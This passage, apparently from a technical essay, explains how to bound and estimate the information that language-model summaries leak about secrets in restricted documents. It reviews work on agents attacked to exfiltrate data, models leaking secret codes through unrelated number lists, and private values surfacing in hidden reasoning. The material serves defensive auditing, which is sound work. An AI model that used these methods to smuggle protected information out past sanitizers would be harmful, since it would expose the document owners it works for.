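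Rules, rather than a language model, produce these summaries. The rules keep at most eight fields or items from each list or group and cut each text field to 512 characters. They also replace email addresses, account numbers and web addresses with placeholders, and remove suspicious markers and tags. The counting bound is still high, because one text field of 512 characters, drawn from the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard, can hold more than 3,300 bits.

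Ma and Schmid tested the rules on 122 pairs of inputs. The two inputs in a pair differed in one sensitive place, and the test was whether their summaries differed too:

| What differed between the inputs | Pairs | Did the summaries differ? |
|---|---|---|
| An identifier that the rules recognise, such as an email address or account number | 55 | Never |
| Text or list items within the limits, a name in plain text, or a malformed identifier | 35 | Always |
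| Content beyond the limits or inside material that the rules remove | 32 | Never |

The placeholders worked when one identifier was swapped for another, though they might not when an email address was added, because that could add a second placeholder. But six of the failed pairs differed in the name of a party to a payment, which was written in plain text instead of as an account number. A takeover memo would normally name its target in plain text too.

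#### What the theorem guarantees

The score for each pair is the *total variation distance*, Δ, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two inputs give to the same set of summaries. It is 0 if both inputs produce the same distribution of summaries and 1 if they never produce the same summary. Fixed rules always give the same summary for the same input, so every pair scores either 0 or 1.

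If a secret has two equally likely values, a reader who sees the summary can guess it correctly with probability (1 + Δ)/2. The maximal leakage is log₂(1 + Δ), because the largest entries in each column of a two-row table add up to 1 + Δ.

The theorem in *SecureClaw* concerns an attacker who controls the agent and tries to tell which of two sets of records it is reading. The attacker's advantage is the difference between the probabilities of answering "the second set" when that is true and when it is false. For m summaries, it satisfies:

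advantage ≤ min(1, Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₘ) + 2 · (chance of guessing a reference ID)

The proof replaces the summaries from one set with those from the other, one at a time. Each replacement can change the attacker's behaviour by at most the Δ for that pair, so all the replacements together can change it by at most the sum of the Δs. The last term is negligible. With 1,000 valid random IDs of 128 bits, an attacker who makes a million guesses has about a 3 in 10³⁰ chance of finding one.

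If the secret is in the first 512 characters of an email, a reader can tell two equally likely values apart every time, and the leakage is 1 bit. Using the average score over the 122 pairs, 0.287, in the formulas would wrongly limit the reader's success rate to 64 percent and the maximal leakage to 0.36 bits.

The average is 35 divided by 122, so it depends on how many pairs of each kind the test contained. It would be 0 if the test contained only swapped email addresses and 1 if it contained only changes in visible text. Ma and Schmid therefore warn that the average is not an upper bound. The theorem requires the Δ for the records in question, and only the worst case, 1, covers all of them.

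The rules may still be worth using. In attack tests with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, information leaked in 3.2 percent of cases with SecureClaw and in 94 percent with no defence. In another benchmark, the agents completed 60.8 percent of ordinary tasks with SecureClaw and 70.1 percent without it. These results are for the whole system, which also checks every action before carrying it out, so they don't isolate the effect of the summaries. The leak rate covers only the attacks that Ma and Schmid tried.

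### Bounds from added noise

Limits below 1 bit require a guarantee about the probabilities themselves. Differential privacy can provide one by adding noise. Suppose that replacing the document with any other never changes the probability of any summary by more than a factor of e^ε, where e is about 2.718 and ε is a number that the designer chooses. Pick any document and call it x₀. Then for every summary y:

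max p(y|x) ≤ e^ε · p(y|x₀)

The maximum is over all documents x. The probabilities p(y|x₀) add up to 1, so adding up both sides over all summaries gives:

Σ max p(y|x) ≤ e^ε

Maximal leakage ≤ log₂ e^ε ≈ 1.44ε bits

The length of the summary and the size of the vocabulary don't appear in this bound. The guarantee also applies to each summary separately. As *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* explains, no single output, however rare, can multiply the chance of a correct guess by more than e^ε.

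If the number of candidates is known, the bound can be lower. Alvim, Andrés and colleagues, in *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow*, prove that with n candidates the leakage is at most:

log₂(n · e^ε / (n − 1 + e^ε))

This approaches 1.44ε as n grows. For the takeover target, where n is 8, the bounds are:

| ε | Bound for any number of candidates | Bound for eight candidates | Highest chance of naming the target |
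|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 bits | 0.13 bits | 13.6% |
| 1 | 1.44 bits | 1.16 bits | 28% |
| 3 | 4.33 bits | 2.57 bits | 74% |

The last column assumes a reader who starts with a one in eight chance of guessing the true value. The bound can't be improved in general, because some channels reach it. One such channel reports the true value with the probability in the last column and otherwise reports one of the other values at random.

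The noise also affects permitted content. Suppose a summary should report which of four equally likely sectors the target is in. If ε = 1 for any change of document, the reader can identify the sector at most 47.5 percent of the time. Raising ε to 5 increases this limit to 98 percent, but the leakage bound for the eight firms is then 2.93 of 3 bits.

#### What private text generation protects

Researchers avoid this trade-off by choosing a smaller *unit* of protection than the whole document, such as a word or a source text. The upper bound in bits that the guarantee gives then depends on how much of the secret is in a single unit.

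The unit of protection in *InvisibleInk* (2025) is a single source text among several that a model uses as references. The method *clips* the model's scores to a set range so that no single text can change them too much, then draws each token at random with probabilities based on the clipped scores. This suits a report based on hundreds of patient files, where no single patient should affect the result much, but not a summary of one memo, because hiding the influence of the only source also hides its content.

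A secret is also less protected when it appears in several texts. If ten memos name the takeover target, changing the target changes all ten. The factor can then be as high as e^(10ε), which gives a bound of 14.4 bits at ε = 1. Alvim and colleagues find the same pattern in databases. If every person's entry has the same number of possible values, their bound for the whole database is the number of people times the bound for one person's entry. For 20 people with eight possible values each, it is 23 bits at ε = 1.

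*DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) protects parts of a single document, which is closer to what a sanitizer model needs. Someone first labels the sensitive tokens, such as names. The model then calculates its output probabilities with and without those tokens, and the method blends the two distributions, keeping the result within a distance set by ε of the one calculated without them. At ε = 0 the labelled tokens have no influence on the output. Higher values improve the text but allow more influence.

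If the limit on distance is a factor of e^ε for the whole summary, the derivation above still works when the version without sensitive tokens replaces x₀. The summary then leaks at most 1.44ε bits beyond what the unlabelled text reveals. In effect, all unlabelled text becomes permitted content. If the labels cover the target's name but not a sentence about its 40 container ships, the summary may repeat that sentence even at ε = 0, and the reader learns that the target is the shipping firm.

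If the limit applies to each token separately, the bound grows with the length of the summary. A factor of e^ε per token can become e^(150ε) over 150 tokens, so the bound is 216ε bits. To keep the bound for the whole summary at 0.14 bits, ε would have to be about 0.0007 per token.

Other methods protect words individually, even though the surrounding words can give clues to a protected word. According to the overview in *DP-MIND* (2026), early versions added noise to each word's vector and then replaced the word with one near the resulting vector. *DP-MIND* also reports that existing methods don't systematically handle documents of a million tokens, where cost and loss of quality become hard to manage.

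All these guarantees are proven for the unit, which is not necessarily the secret. Before converting ε to bits, one has to work out how many units could change if the secret changed. This may be a few tokens for a named field that appears once in a memo, but it could be most of the memo if the secret is that the talks are failing.

### Program analysis and language models

Security researchers also bound leakage in ordinary software by following the secret through the program. In the simplest version, *tainting*, a tool marks the secret inputs and then marks anything the program calculates from a marked value. The number of marked bits in the output is an upper bound on the leakage, but it is often far too high because many marked bits may depend on the same small piece of information.

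*Quantitative information flow as network flow capacity* (McCamant and Ernst, 2008) lowers this bound by treating a run of the program as a network of pipes. Each value is a pipe whose capacity is the number of bits it can hold, and the program's operations connect the pipes. The leakage can't exceed the largest possible flow from the secret inputs to the output, which is limited by the narrowest point in between. The tool also accounts for indirect flows, as when a program tests a secret and then prints one of two fixed messages. In one example, a program that counts punctuation marks has 64 marked output bits, but only 9 bits of information can reach them.

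McCamant tested the tool on a photograph of 375,120 bits. One program hid the subject by shrinking the picture to a five-by-five grid of pixels and enlarging it again. All the information in the output had to pass through that small grid, and the tool reported a bound of 1,464 bits. Another program twisted the picture until the subject was unrecognisable. It never reduced the picture to a smaller form, so the bound was the full 375,120 bits. The high bound was a useful warning, because twisting the picture back produced something close to the original.

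The tool also worked on a calendar program that shows colleagues when someone is busy. The display has 18 squares, each marked busy or free, so it can reveal at most 18 bits about the person's appointments. The display again has a fixed form, but here the tool found the limit by examining the program.

These results apply only to the runs the tool observed. McCamant notes that other runs may leak more, and that covering every possible run of a large program was not yet practical. Even for a single run, the method is of little use for a language model. The scores for each token depend on the whole context, including the tokens already written, so almost every number in the calculation counts as secret.

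The numbers inside a language model also have far more capacity than its output. If the model represents each token internally by 4,096 numbers of 16 bits, one such vector can hold 65,536 bits, while a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can hold only 16.6. As with the twisted photograph, there is no bottleneck before the output, so the bound is still 16.6 bits per token, or about 2,490 bits for the summary. The designer can create an earlier bottleneck by making the model fill in a form first, but then the bound comes from counting the possible completed forms.

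Tracking bits this way also doesn't account for randomness. A model that writes "software" with probability 0.51 for one memo and 0.49 for another leaks very little, but the analysis records only that the word depends on the memo. In *Probabilistic Point-to-Point Information Leakage*, Chothia, Kawamoto and colleagues account for randomness exactly by computing the probability of every combination of secrets and outputs.

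In one of their examples, a program prints the key of a one-time pad and later prints the secret encrypted with that key. Only the two outputs together reveal the secret, so one can't bound the leakage of a summary by checking each word separately.

Chothia and colleagues' exact method suits programs of low to moderate complexity. For larger programs, they run the program many times and estimate the leakage from the results, which gives a confidence interval instead of a proven upper bound.

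## Computing leakage from the model's token probabilities

A language model is far too large for the exact method of Chothia and colleagues, but unlike most programs, it computes a probability for every token. For any document x and summary y, the product of the summary's token probabilities is p(y|x). Someone with *white-box* access, meaning access to the token probabilities, can therefore compute any single cell of the channel table, and a sample of cells is enough to estimate the leakage about a short list of candidate secrets.

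### The procedure

1. Fix a candidate set of N secrets. For the takeover memo, N is 8.
2. Write one version of the document for each candidate, changing whatever would be different if that candidate were the true one.
3. Have the sanitizer model write the same number of summaries of each version, with the instructions and settings that the organisation will really use.
4. Score every summary under every candidate. Put the candidate's version in the model's context, feed in the finished summary, and multiply the probabilities of its tokens.
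5. Turn the scores into *posterior probabilities*, which are the probabilities a reader should give to the candidates after seeing the summary. If the candidates were equally likely beforehand, each posterior is that candidate's score divided by the sum of all N scores.
6. Take the largest posterior for each summary and average these over all the summaries.

A reader who names the most probable candidate is right with exactly that probability, so the average estimates the vulnerability after release. It also gives the maximal leakage over the candidate set:

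Maximal leakage = log₂(N · average largest posterior)

This follows from the column formula. With equally likely candidates, the largest posterior for summary y is max p(y|x) / (N · p(y)), where p(y) is the overall probability of y. Summaries are sampled with probability p(y), so averaging cancels the p(y) in the denominator and leaves the sum of the largest column entries divided by N. Multiplying by N recovers the sum, so there is no need to list every column.

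The noisy takeover summary, which names the sector 90 percent of the time and otherwise says "a firm", is small enough to check by hand:

| Summary | How often it occurs | Largest posterior | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "shipping" | 0.1125 | 1 | 0.1125 |
| "mining" | 0.1125 | 1 | 0.1125 |
| "retail" | 0.225 | 1/2 | 0.1125 |
| "software" | 0.45 | 1/4 | 0.1125 |
| "a firm" | 0.1 | 1/8 | 0.0125 |
| Average | | | 0.4625 |

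Eight times 0.4625 is 3.7, and log₂ 3.7 is 1.89 bits, the same as before.

The scores for real sentences are tiny, so programs add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. Suppose the base-2 logarithms of a paragraph's scores are −210, −211, −211 and −213 for the four software firms, and below −230 for the other firms. Dividing each score by the best one gives 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/8 for the software firms, and less than a millionth for each of the others. The posteriors for the software firms are then 47, 23.5, 23.5 and 6 percent. Most of the 210 bits come from wording that is equally likely for all the software firms, so they cancel in the division.

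The same scores can be used to compute other measures of leakage without running the model again. The Shannon leakage, computed from the average entropy of the posteriors, is 1.58 bits for the noisy summary. For a reader who gives the shipping firm a 40 percent chance, one multiplies each score by that reader's prior before dividing, and weights the summaries by the same prior. That reader's chance of naming the target rises from 0.40 to 0.63, a leakage of 0.66 bits. To measure leakage beyond the permitted content, one compares only candidates in the same sector and takes the highest result.

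#### Sampling error and a check

The average is subject to sampling error. With 100 summaries per candidate, the estimate for the noisy summary would fall between about 1.86 and 1.92 bits 95 percent of the time. Showing that leakage is very low can take many more summaries. Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of values in a fixed range, gives an upper limit without any assumption about how the posteriors are spread. It requires about 14,000 summaries to show with 95 percent confidence that leakage about the eight firms is at most 0.1 bits, even if every posterior turns out to be 1/8. Inequalities that use the observed spread need far fewer when the posteriors barely vary.

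The experimenter knows which candidate produced each summary and can use this to check the posteriors. If they are correct, the fraction of summaries for which the most probable candidate is the true one should be close to the largest posterior averaged over all summaries. If that average is 0.90 but the most probable candidate is right only 60 percent of the time, the scores do not describe the system that wrote the summaries.

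### What it costs

The model has to write m summaries and score each one once for each of the N candidates, which makes m × N scores. In the takeover example, 100 summaries for each of the 8 candidates means 800 summaries and 6,400 scores. Scoring a summary is faster than writing it, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once.

Most of the computation goes into processing long documents. If the memo has 5,000 tokens and each summary has 150, processing the memo and a summary for every score takes 33 million tokens. Processing each version of the memo once and reusing the result would take 1 million. Standard software may not allow this. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, normally stores such results, but according to its user guide, it ignores them and reprocesses the whole prompt when someone requests the probabilities of a supplied text.

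The number of candidates matters more. With 10,000 four-digit PINs, even 1,000 summaries require 10 million scores. Splitting the candidates into groups and scoring each summary only within its own group reduces the work. The largest entry in a column cannot exceed the sum of each group's largest entry in that column, so adding the groups' sums of these largest entries gives an upper bound. In the noisy takeover example, the four software firms give a sum of 1 and the other four give 2.8, so the bound is log₂ 3.8, or 1.93 bits, close to the true 1.89. But ten groups that each leak nothing still give a bound of log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, so this works only with a few large groups.

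No scoring is necessary at temperature zero if the arithmetic is deterministic. The model summarizes each version once, and the maximal leakage is the logarithm of the number of different summaries.

### Hidden reasoning

Many current models write a long passage of reasoning before they answer, and the application usually hides it. The probability of the summary is then a sum over every passage z that the model might have written first:

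p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x) · p(y|x, z)

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025), which concerns training rather than leakage, calls this sum intractable because there are too many possible passages.

One could sample some passages and average p(y|x, z) over them. This estimate is right on average but can be far off for any one sample. Suppose that one passage in a thousand contains the plan that a particular summary follows, and that the summary has probability 10^(−20) after such a passage and 10^(−40) after any other. Its true probability is about 10^(−23), but nine times in ten a sample of 100 passages includes no such passage and gives an estimate of 10^(−40). Adding the passage that actually preceded the summary makes matters worse, because it unfairly raises the score of the true candidate, the only one for which the experimenter has such a passage.

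*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025), also about training, uses a lower bound that is easier to estimate:

log p(y|x) ≥ average of log p(y|x, z)

The average is over passages that the model writes for x. The two sides are equal only if the passages that lead to this answer are no different from the model's passages in general. A lower bound is of little help for computing leakage, because a posterior depends on the ratio between scores. If two candidates have the same true score but the bound is 3 bits too low for one of them, the other appears to have a posterior of 8/9 instead of 1/2.

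The experimenter can instead treat the reasoning as if the reader could see it, and score the reasoning and summary together, which takes only one pass per candidate. This is safe because hiding the reasoning is post-processing, so by the data-processing inequality the summary alone cannot have higher maximal leakage than the reasoning and summary together.

This upper bound can be very loose. Suppose the model writes the noisy takeover summary and names the target in its hidden reasoning in half of all runs. If the reasoning adds nothing to the summary in the other half, a reader who saw both would guess the target correctly 73 percent of the time. The bound is then 2.55 bits, although the summary leaks only 1.89. If the model always names the target in its reasoning, the bound is 3 bits, however little the summary leaks.

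Reasoning like this is common. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) tested four families of models and found that 3 to 49 percent of complete replies contained protected information in the reasoning but not in the answer. Olmo 3.1 32B Think, an open model, rarely leaked in its answers but exposed protected records in half of its replies when the reasoning was included. Telling models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference. In *Leaky Thoughts* (2025), models that were supposed to reason with placeholders still used at least one private value 19 to 78 percent of the time. For models like these, the visible-reasoning bound will often show little more than that the model has read the document. Switching off the reasoning, where the model allows it, makes the calculation exact again, but the result applies only to a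 system that also runs without reasoning.

### The rest of the document

Replacing only the target's name can hide a leak. If all eight versions keep the sentence about the target's 40 container ships, a summary that mentions the ships has a similar score under every candidate, so the measured leakage is close to zero even though the ships reveal the target. The second step of the procedure is therefore the hardest to do well, because someone has to rewrite every detail that depends on the secret. The measurement will miss leakage through any detail they overlook.

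Details unrelated to the secret raise a different problem. With a single fixed memo, small changes in the name may lead to recognisably different wording. At temperature zero, the eight versions could easily produce eight different summaries, which is a leakage of 3 bits. But only a reader who has the rest of the memo and can run the model could exploit this. Other readers can't tell whether a phrase comes from the target's name or from something else in the memo. For them, each score should be an average over the possible versions r of the rest of the document:

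p(y|x) = Σ p(r|x) · p(y|x, r)

If the rest of the document is unrelated to the secret, the leakage to a reader who doesn't know the rest can't exceed the highest leakage across all its fixed versions. This maximum is the conditional maximal leakage defined in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, with the rest of the document as the reader's side information. The twenty invented memos are only a sample, though, and another memo might give a higher figure.

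Averaging over a few invented memos can also create false leakage. If a dinner in Lisbon appears in only one memo, and that memo is about the mining firm, any summary that mentions Lisbon will point to the mining firm. To avoid this, one can combine each set of unrelated details with every candidate, so that the Lisbon dinner appears in a memo about each of the eight candidates.

### Filters, retries and truncated sampling

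The token probabilities describe the model's drafts, but the reader sees the text that the application releases. Suppose every draft mentions three of the eight firms, chosen at random, as companies in the news. The drafts leak nothing, because the choice doesn't depend on the target. A filter then rejects any draft that names the target, and the model writes another. A reader who knows about the filter can rule out all three firms in the released summary, so five candidates remain and the summary leaks log₂(8/5), or 0.68 bits. Leakage computed from the token probabilities without correcting for the filter would still be zero.

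The correction is simple given an estimate of A(x), the share of drafts about candidate x that pass the filter. Rejected drafts get probability zero under x, and accepted drafts get p(y|x) / A(x). If the application shows a refusal instead of trying again, accepted drafts keep their original probabilities and the refusal is one more output with probability 1 − A(x). In this example, showing a refusal would leak 0.46 bits, less than retrying.

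The check described earlier would not catch the missing filter. The uncorrected scores are equal for all eight candidates, so they imply that a guess will be right one time in eight, which is how often guesses based on them are right. The check detects overconfident or underconfident posteriors, but it can't detect information missing from the scores.

The software that draws the tokens may also change the probabilities. Besides the temperature, many systems use *top-p sampling*, which keeps only the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a set level, such as 0.95, and discards the rest. Suppose the next word has these probabilities for two memos:

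| Next word | First memo | Second memo |
|---|---|---|
| "software" | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| "technology" | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| "cloud" | 0.04 | 0.06 |

For the first memo, "software" and "technology" have a combined probability of 0.96, so the system discards "cloud". For the second, their combined probability is only 0.94, so the system keeps "cloud". Under the original probabilities, a summary containing "cloud" has a 60 percent posterior probability of coming from the second memo. Truncation raises this to 100 percent.

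vLLM returns the original probabilities by default, taken before the temperature and truncation apply, and has a separate setting for the adjusted ones. Even the adjusted ones need care, because rounding can push a token just below the cut-off when the model scores it. A single false zero among 150 tokens eliminates a candidate entirely. It is worth checking how many of the zeros depend on tokens near the cut-off.

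### Candidates left out

Leakage measured on part of the candidate set can be lower than the leakage for the whole set. If someone tests the noisy takeover summary with only the four software firms, all four rows are the same, each firm's posterior is 1/4 and the measured leakage is zero. Adding the other four firms raises it to 1.89 bits. Adding a row to the channel table cannot lower the largest entry in any column, so it cannot lower maximal leakage.

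The reader's chance of naming the secret, by contrast, usually falls as the list of candidates grows, because there are more ways to be wrong. A test with few candidates can therefore overstate the risk by this measure and understate it by the other. If the full set is too large to test, the sample should include candidates that would lead to very different documents.

### A measurement with four-digit codes

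In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) applied a similar calculation to text that seemed unrelated to the secret. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a four-digit code, told it to keep the code secret, and asked it for lists of random numbers. They then scored each list under five conditions, four with different codes and one with no code. This design avoided several of the obstacles above because the model's reasoning mode was off, only the code changed between versions, and the code was a randomly chosen number with no connection to anything else in the prompt.

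Bhardwaj and colleagues report how often the highest-scoring condition was the true one. Using this success rate in place of the average largest posterior in the leakage formula gives a lower bound on the leakage, apart from sampling error, because no method of guessing is right more often than choosing the condition with the largest posterior. The success rates below are theirs, and the bits follow from the formula. With five conditions, the leakage can be at most 2.32 bits.

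| What the model wrote | Right guesses | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| One list of ten even numbers | 77.2% | 1.95 bits |
| One list of 32 numbers | 64.8% | 1.70 bits |
| A list written after a warning about a leakage audit | 44.0% | 1.14 bits |
| A list using only the numbers 1 to 10 | 20.0% | 0 bits |

Copying explains little of the first result, because success stayed above 73 percent after the researchers removed every list that contained the code, a rearrangement of its digits, or a number that differed from it in one digit. The lists in the last row were nearly identical under all conditions, so the code can have had little effect on them.

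They also tried to identify the code among all 10,000 possibilities by combining several lists. These had all passed the strict filter. To choose the number of lists, they used 12 codes:

| Lists per code | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code ranked first | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Code in the top five | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

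Each list shifts the odds slightly, and the shifts add up. The dips at 10 and 30 lists probably reflect the small number of codes and the approximations in the search. They can't be a real loss of information, because an ideal reader can always ignore the extra lists.

Given about 20 lists for each of 50 new codes, the method ranked the true code first for 24 codes, in the top five for 36 and in the top ten for 42. Ranking 24 of 50 first is a leakage of about 12.2 of the possible 13.3 bits. The 95 percent confidence interval for this success rate is 35 to 61 percent, which corresponds to 11.8 to 12.6 bits. The range in bits looks precise only because of the logarithm. Even a 10 percent success rate would give a leakage of 10 bits, so the success rate should be reported alongside the leakage.

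With so many candidates, counting right guesses is also a poor way to measure low leakage. Identifying none of 12 codes from one list is compatible with a true success rate of up to 22 percent, or 11 bits of leakage. The average posterior probability of the true code would be much more informative, because it increases when a summary raises that probability from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, even though the reader's guess is still probably wrong.

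The scores in this experiment can't be used to compute such an average. Bhardwaj and colleagues divided the logarithm of each score by the number of tokens so that longer lists would not count for more. This doesn't change the ranking for a single list, which has the same length under every candidate, but it hides how strong the evidence is. If one candidate's score is 32 times another's for a 50-token list, the posteriors are 97 and 3 percent, but after the division they would appear to be 52 and 48 percent.

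Scoring every code on 20 lists would have taken 200,000 model runs per secret, so the researchers scored only a shortlist of a few hundred codes on all the lists. In four of the 50 cases, the true code was not on the shortlist. An exhaustive calculation with proper posteriors would probably find more leakage.

The method worked less well on other models. With seven conditions, where a blind guess is right 14.3 percent of the time, it identified the condition from one list in 68.6 percent of trials for Qwen3-8B, 59.1 percent for Phi-3.5-Mini and 44.3 percent for OLMo-2-7B. In a small test with all 10,000 codes, it found one of six codes for Phi and none of six for OLMo. Scoring Qwen's lists with either of the other models worked much worse than scoring them with Qwen itself, so an auditor needs the probabilities of the model that writes the summaries.

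Adding random noise to Qwen's scores for number tokens seemed to help. Success fell from four of six codes to one, and to none with stronger noise. But the model's weights were stored at different precision in the runs with and without noise. The researchers also calculated the candidates' scores without the noise, and a reader who accounted for the noise might do better.

#### From number lists to summaries

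These results show that a secret can change unrelated wording, but they don't measure how much a summary leaks. A list of random numbers consists almost entirely of arbitrary choices, and even a slight influence from the secret can change each one. A summary has fewer arbitrary choices because the document determines most of its content. But the secret in a restricted document, unlike a random code, is usually connected to what the summary has to discuss. Bhardwaj and colleagues leave free-form text to future work.

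Fairoze and colleagues, who worked only from the text of eight commercial models' replies, found that requests for lists of numbers accounted for most of the leakage about secret numbers, while open-ended requests leaked almost nothing. They attribute this to avoidance, meaning that a model told to protect a number writes it less often than chance would predict. They could not recover other numbers of the same length in the prompt. A summary that contains no four-digit numbers gives the model little opportunity to avoid one.

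The secret words that Holtzman and West used leaked into stories, but when the same models wrote five-paragraph essays, only Llama 4 leaked clearly, at 71 percent compared with 50 percent for guessing. Summaries have a fixed structure like essays, but a model that chooses its own essay topic can avoid the secret, while a sanitizer model has to write about the document that contains it.

Results from small models may also be a poor guide to large ones. Holtzman and West found no detectable leakage in stories by Llama models with 3 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but 84 percent accuracy for one with 70 billion. Stricter instructions can have opposite effects on different models. They reduced leakage from Qwen3-8B, but Fairoze and colleagues found that the most emphatic wording for Claude Opus 4.6 raised the accuracy of guessing each digit from no better than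 chance to 64 percent. An estimate therefore applies only to the model and instructions tested.

Organisations that run an open model can make this calculation for their own documents, but customers of a commercial model often cannot. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message stating that token probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". A service that reports probabilities only for the text it writes is not enough either, because the fourth step needs the probability of each summary given documents that did not produce it.

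## Estimating leakage from sampled summaries

A customer who sees only a commercial model's text can still estimate leakage by experiment. They write memos about known targets, send each one to the sanitizer model with the organisation's real instructions, and record every summary with its target. Because they can't use likelihood scoring to calculate exact odds from a single summary, they must estimate how well the best possible reader could guess the target from a limited number of labelled examples.

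### Counting repeated summaries

The simplest method is to fill in the channel table by counting. If 90 of 100 summaries of the shipping memo say only "shipping", the tester puts 0.9 in that cell. *F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) describes two established tools that work this way, LeakWatch and leakiEst. LeakWatch needs many more runs than the number of secrets multiplied by the number of outputs. The noisy takeover summary has 8 × 5 = 40 cells, so a few thousand runs are plenty.

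Counting fails when outputs rarely repeat. With 10,000 equally likely outputs, 37 percent have not appeared after 10,000 runs, and for those the counts give no better guess than the prior. Paragraphs hardly ever repeat. Suppose the tester collects 100 summaries of each of the eight memos and no two are alike. Every summary then occurs with exactly one firm, so the leakage estimated from the counts is 3 bits, as if a reader could always name the target. But a new summary matches none of the old ones, so a reader who relies on the counts is right one time in eight, which is a leakage of zero. The true leakage could be anywhere between zero and 3 bits.

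Cherubin and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in location data. They took real check-ins from 400 small areas of San Francisco and added random noise to each position, which gave 115,600 possible outputs. The true min-entropy leakage was 1.99 bits. The counting tool leakiEst estimated 2.59 bits, and their own tool, which tests its guesses on data it has not used before, estimated 1.86.

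### Learning from similar summaries

The F-BLEAU tool adds two methods for handling outputs that don't appear in the collected examples. The *nearest-neighbour* method finds the example with the most similar output and guesses that example's secret. The other method takes a vote among several of the nearest examples, and the number of votes grows slowly with the amount of data. Given enough data, both methods do as well as the best possible reader on any system with a finite number of outputs.

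How much data is enough depends on the system. Cherubin and colleagues counted the runs each method needed on artificial systems whose true leakage they knew:

| System | Counting | Nearest neighbour | Vote among neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 secrets, 10,000 outputs, little noise | 35,016 | 333 | 458 |
| The same, with noise spread five times as wide | 152,904 | 152,698 | 68,058 |
| 100 secrets, 100 outputs, random table | 10,070 | 10,070 | 10,070 |
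| 2 secrets, 10,000 outputs, neighbours always mislead | 22,908 | 29,863 | 62,325 |

In the first system, each secret has its own point on a line, and the output usually lands close to that point. A new output almost always has the same secret as its neighbours, so 333 runs are enough. With wider noise, the regions around the points overlap, and a single neighbour is little help in guessing the secret. In the random table, the closeness of two outputs is unrelated to whether they share a secret. Cherubin and colleagues built the last system so that the outputs on either side of each output always belong to the other secret.

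No method is best on every system. Under the *no-free-lunch theorem* from machine learning, all methods, including random guessing, do equally well on outputs that were not in the training data when results are averaged over all possible systems. For any two methods, each learns faster than the other on some system. Cherubin and colleagues therefore recommend running several methods and using whichever converges fastest.

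The tester has to decide what makes summaries "similar", for example by counting shared words or by comparing vectors that represent the texts' meaning. If the secret is which firm is the target, summaries about the same firm probably resemble each other. But shared words can mislead if the secret is whether the talks are failing, because "The talks are on schedule" and "The talks are not on schedule" share almost all their words but correspond to opposite secrets.

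### What a success rate proves

One can also train a classifier, often called a *decoder*, to name the secret from the summary. Nobody knows in advance how close a trained decoder will come to the best possible reader, but it can't do better. Let f(y) be the decoder's guess after seeing summary y. Its chance of being right is:

Σ p(f(y)) · p(y|f(y)) ≤ Σ max p(x) · p(y|x) = V(X|Y)

The sums are over the summaries y, and the maximum is over the secrets x. For each summary, the decoder's guess adds one of the products p(x) · p(y|x) to its sum, and the best reader's guess adds the largest. The decoder's success rate is therefore a lower bound on vulnerability, and dividing it by the reader's chance of guessing the secret before seeing the summary gives a lower bound on min-entropy leakage.

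Suppose a decoder names the takeover target correctly in 120 of 400 new summaries. Its success rate is 30 percent, compared with 12.5 percent without the summaries, which gives a leakage of 1.26 bits. With 95 percent confidence, the true success rate is at least 26 percent, so the leakage is at least 1.07 bits. This bound assumes that the test summaries are a fair sample of what readers will see, but it assumes nothing about how the model writes.

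The test summaries must also come from memos that the decoder was not trained on. Otherwise, it may identify a memo by some unrelated detail, such as a dinner in Lisbon. Trying many decoders on the same test data also inflates the result. If someone tests 20 useless decoders on 100 summaries each, the best will typically score about 19 percent, which looks like 0.6 bits of leakage. Choosing the decoder on one batch of summaries and scoring it on another avoids this problem.

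Detecting a small leak requires a large sample. Cherubin and colleagues reanalysed about 1,000 response times from European passports, where a difference in timing could let someone track the holder. For two of the passports, leakiEst had found no evidence of a leak. F-BLEAU guessed correctly 51 and 54 percent of the time, against 50 percent for chance, and the researchers take this as proof that an attack exists. But with 1,000 examples, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so the 51 percent result could easily be luck and the 54 percent result is only just outside the margin.

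A decoder that gives probabilities also yields a lower bound on Shannon leakage:

I(X;Y) ≥ H(X) − average of log₂(1/q(x|y))

Here q(x|y) is the probability the decoder gives to the true secret. Any error in the decoder's probabilities raises the average. The bound also requires the entropy H(X), which the tester knows exactly because they drew the secrets at random from a fixed list.

### How many samples an estimate needs

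A lower bound may be far below the true leakage, so it would be better to estimate the leakage itself to a known accuracy. Issa and colleagues, in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, worked out how many samples this takes for maximal leakage when nothing is known about the channel. Let |Y| be the number of possible outputs, |X| the number of secrets and θ the probability of the rarest secret. Apart from constants that depend on the accuracy required:

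- no method can succeed on every channel with fewer than about |Y| / (θ · log |Y|) samples
- |Y| · log |X| / θ samples are always enough

The rarest secret's row counts fully towards maximal leakage, even if that secret never appears in the sample. A tester who chooses the secrets can avoid this problem by using each of the eight firms equally often.

The number of outputs is harder to deal with. For the five-field form with 1,024 possible answers, their formula guarantees that 31 million runs are enough to estimate leakage about the eight firms to within 0.14 bits, with 90 percent confidence. For a 150-token paragraph, the minimum number of runs has more than 700 digits.

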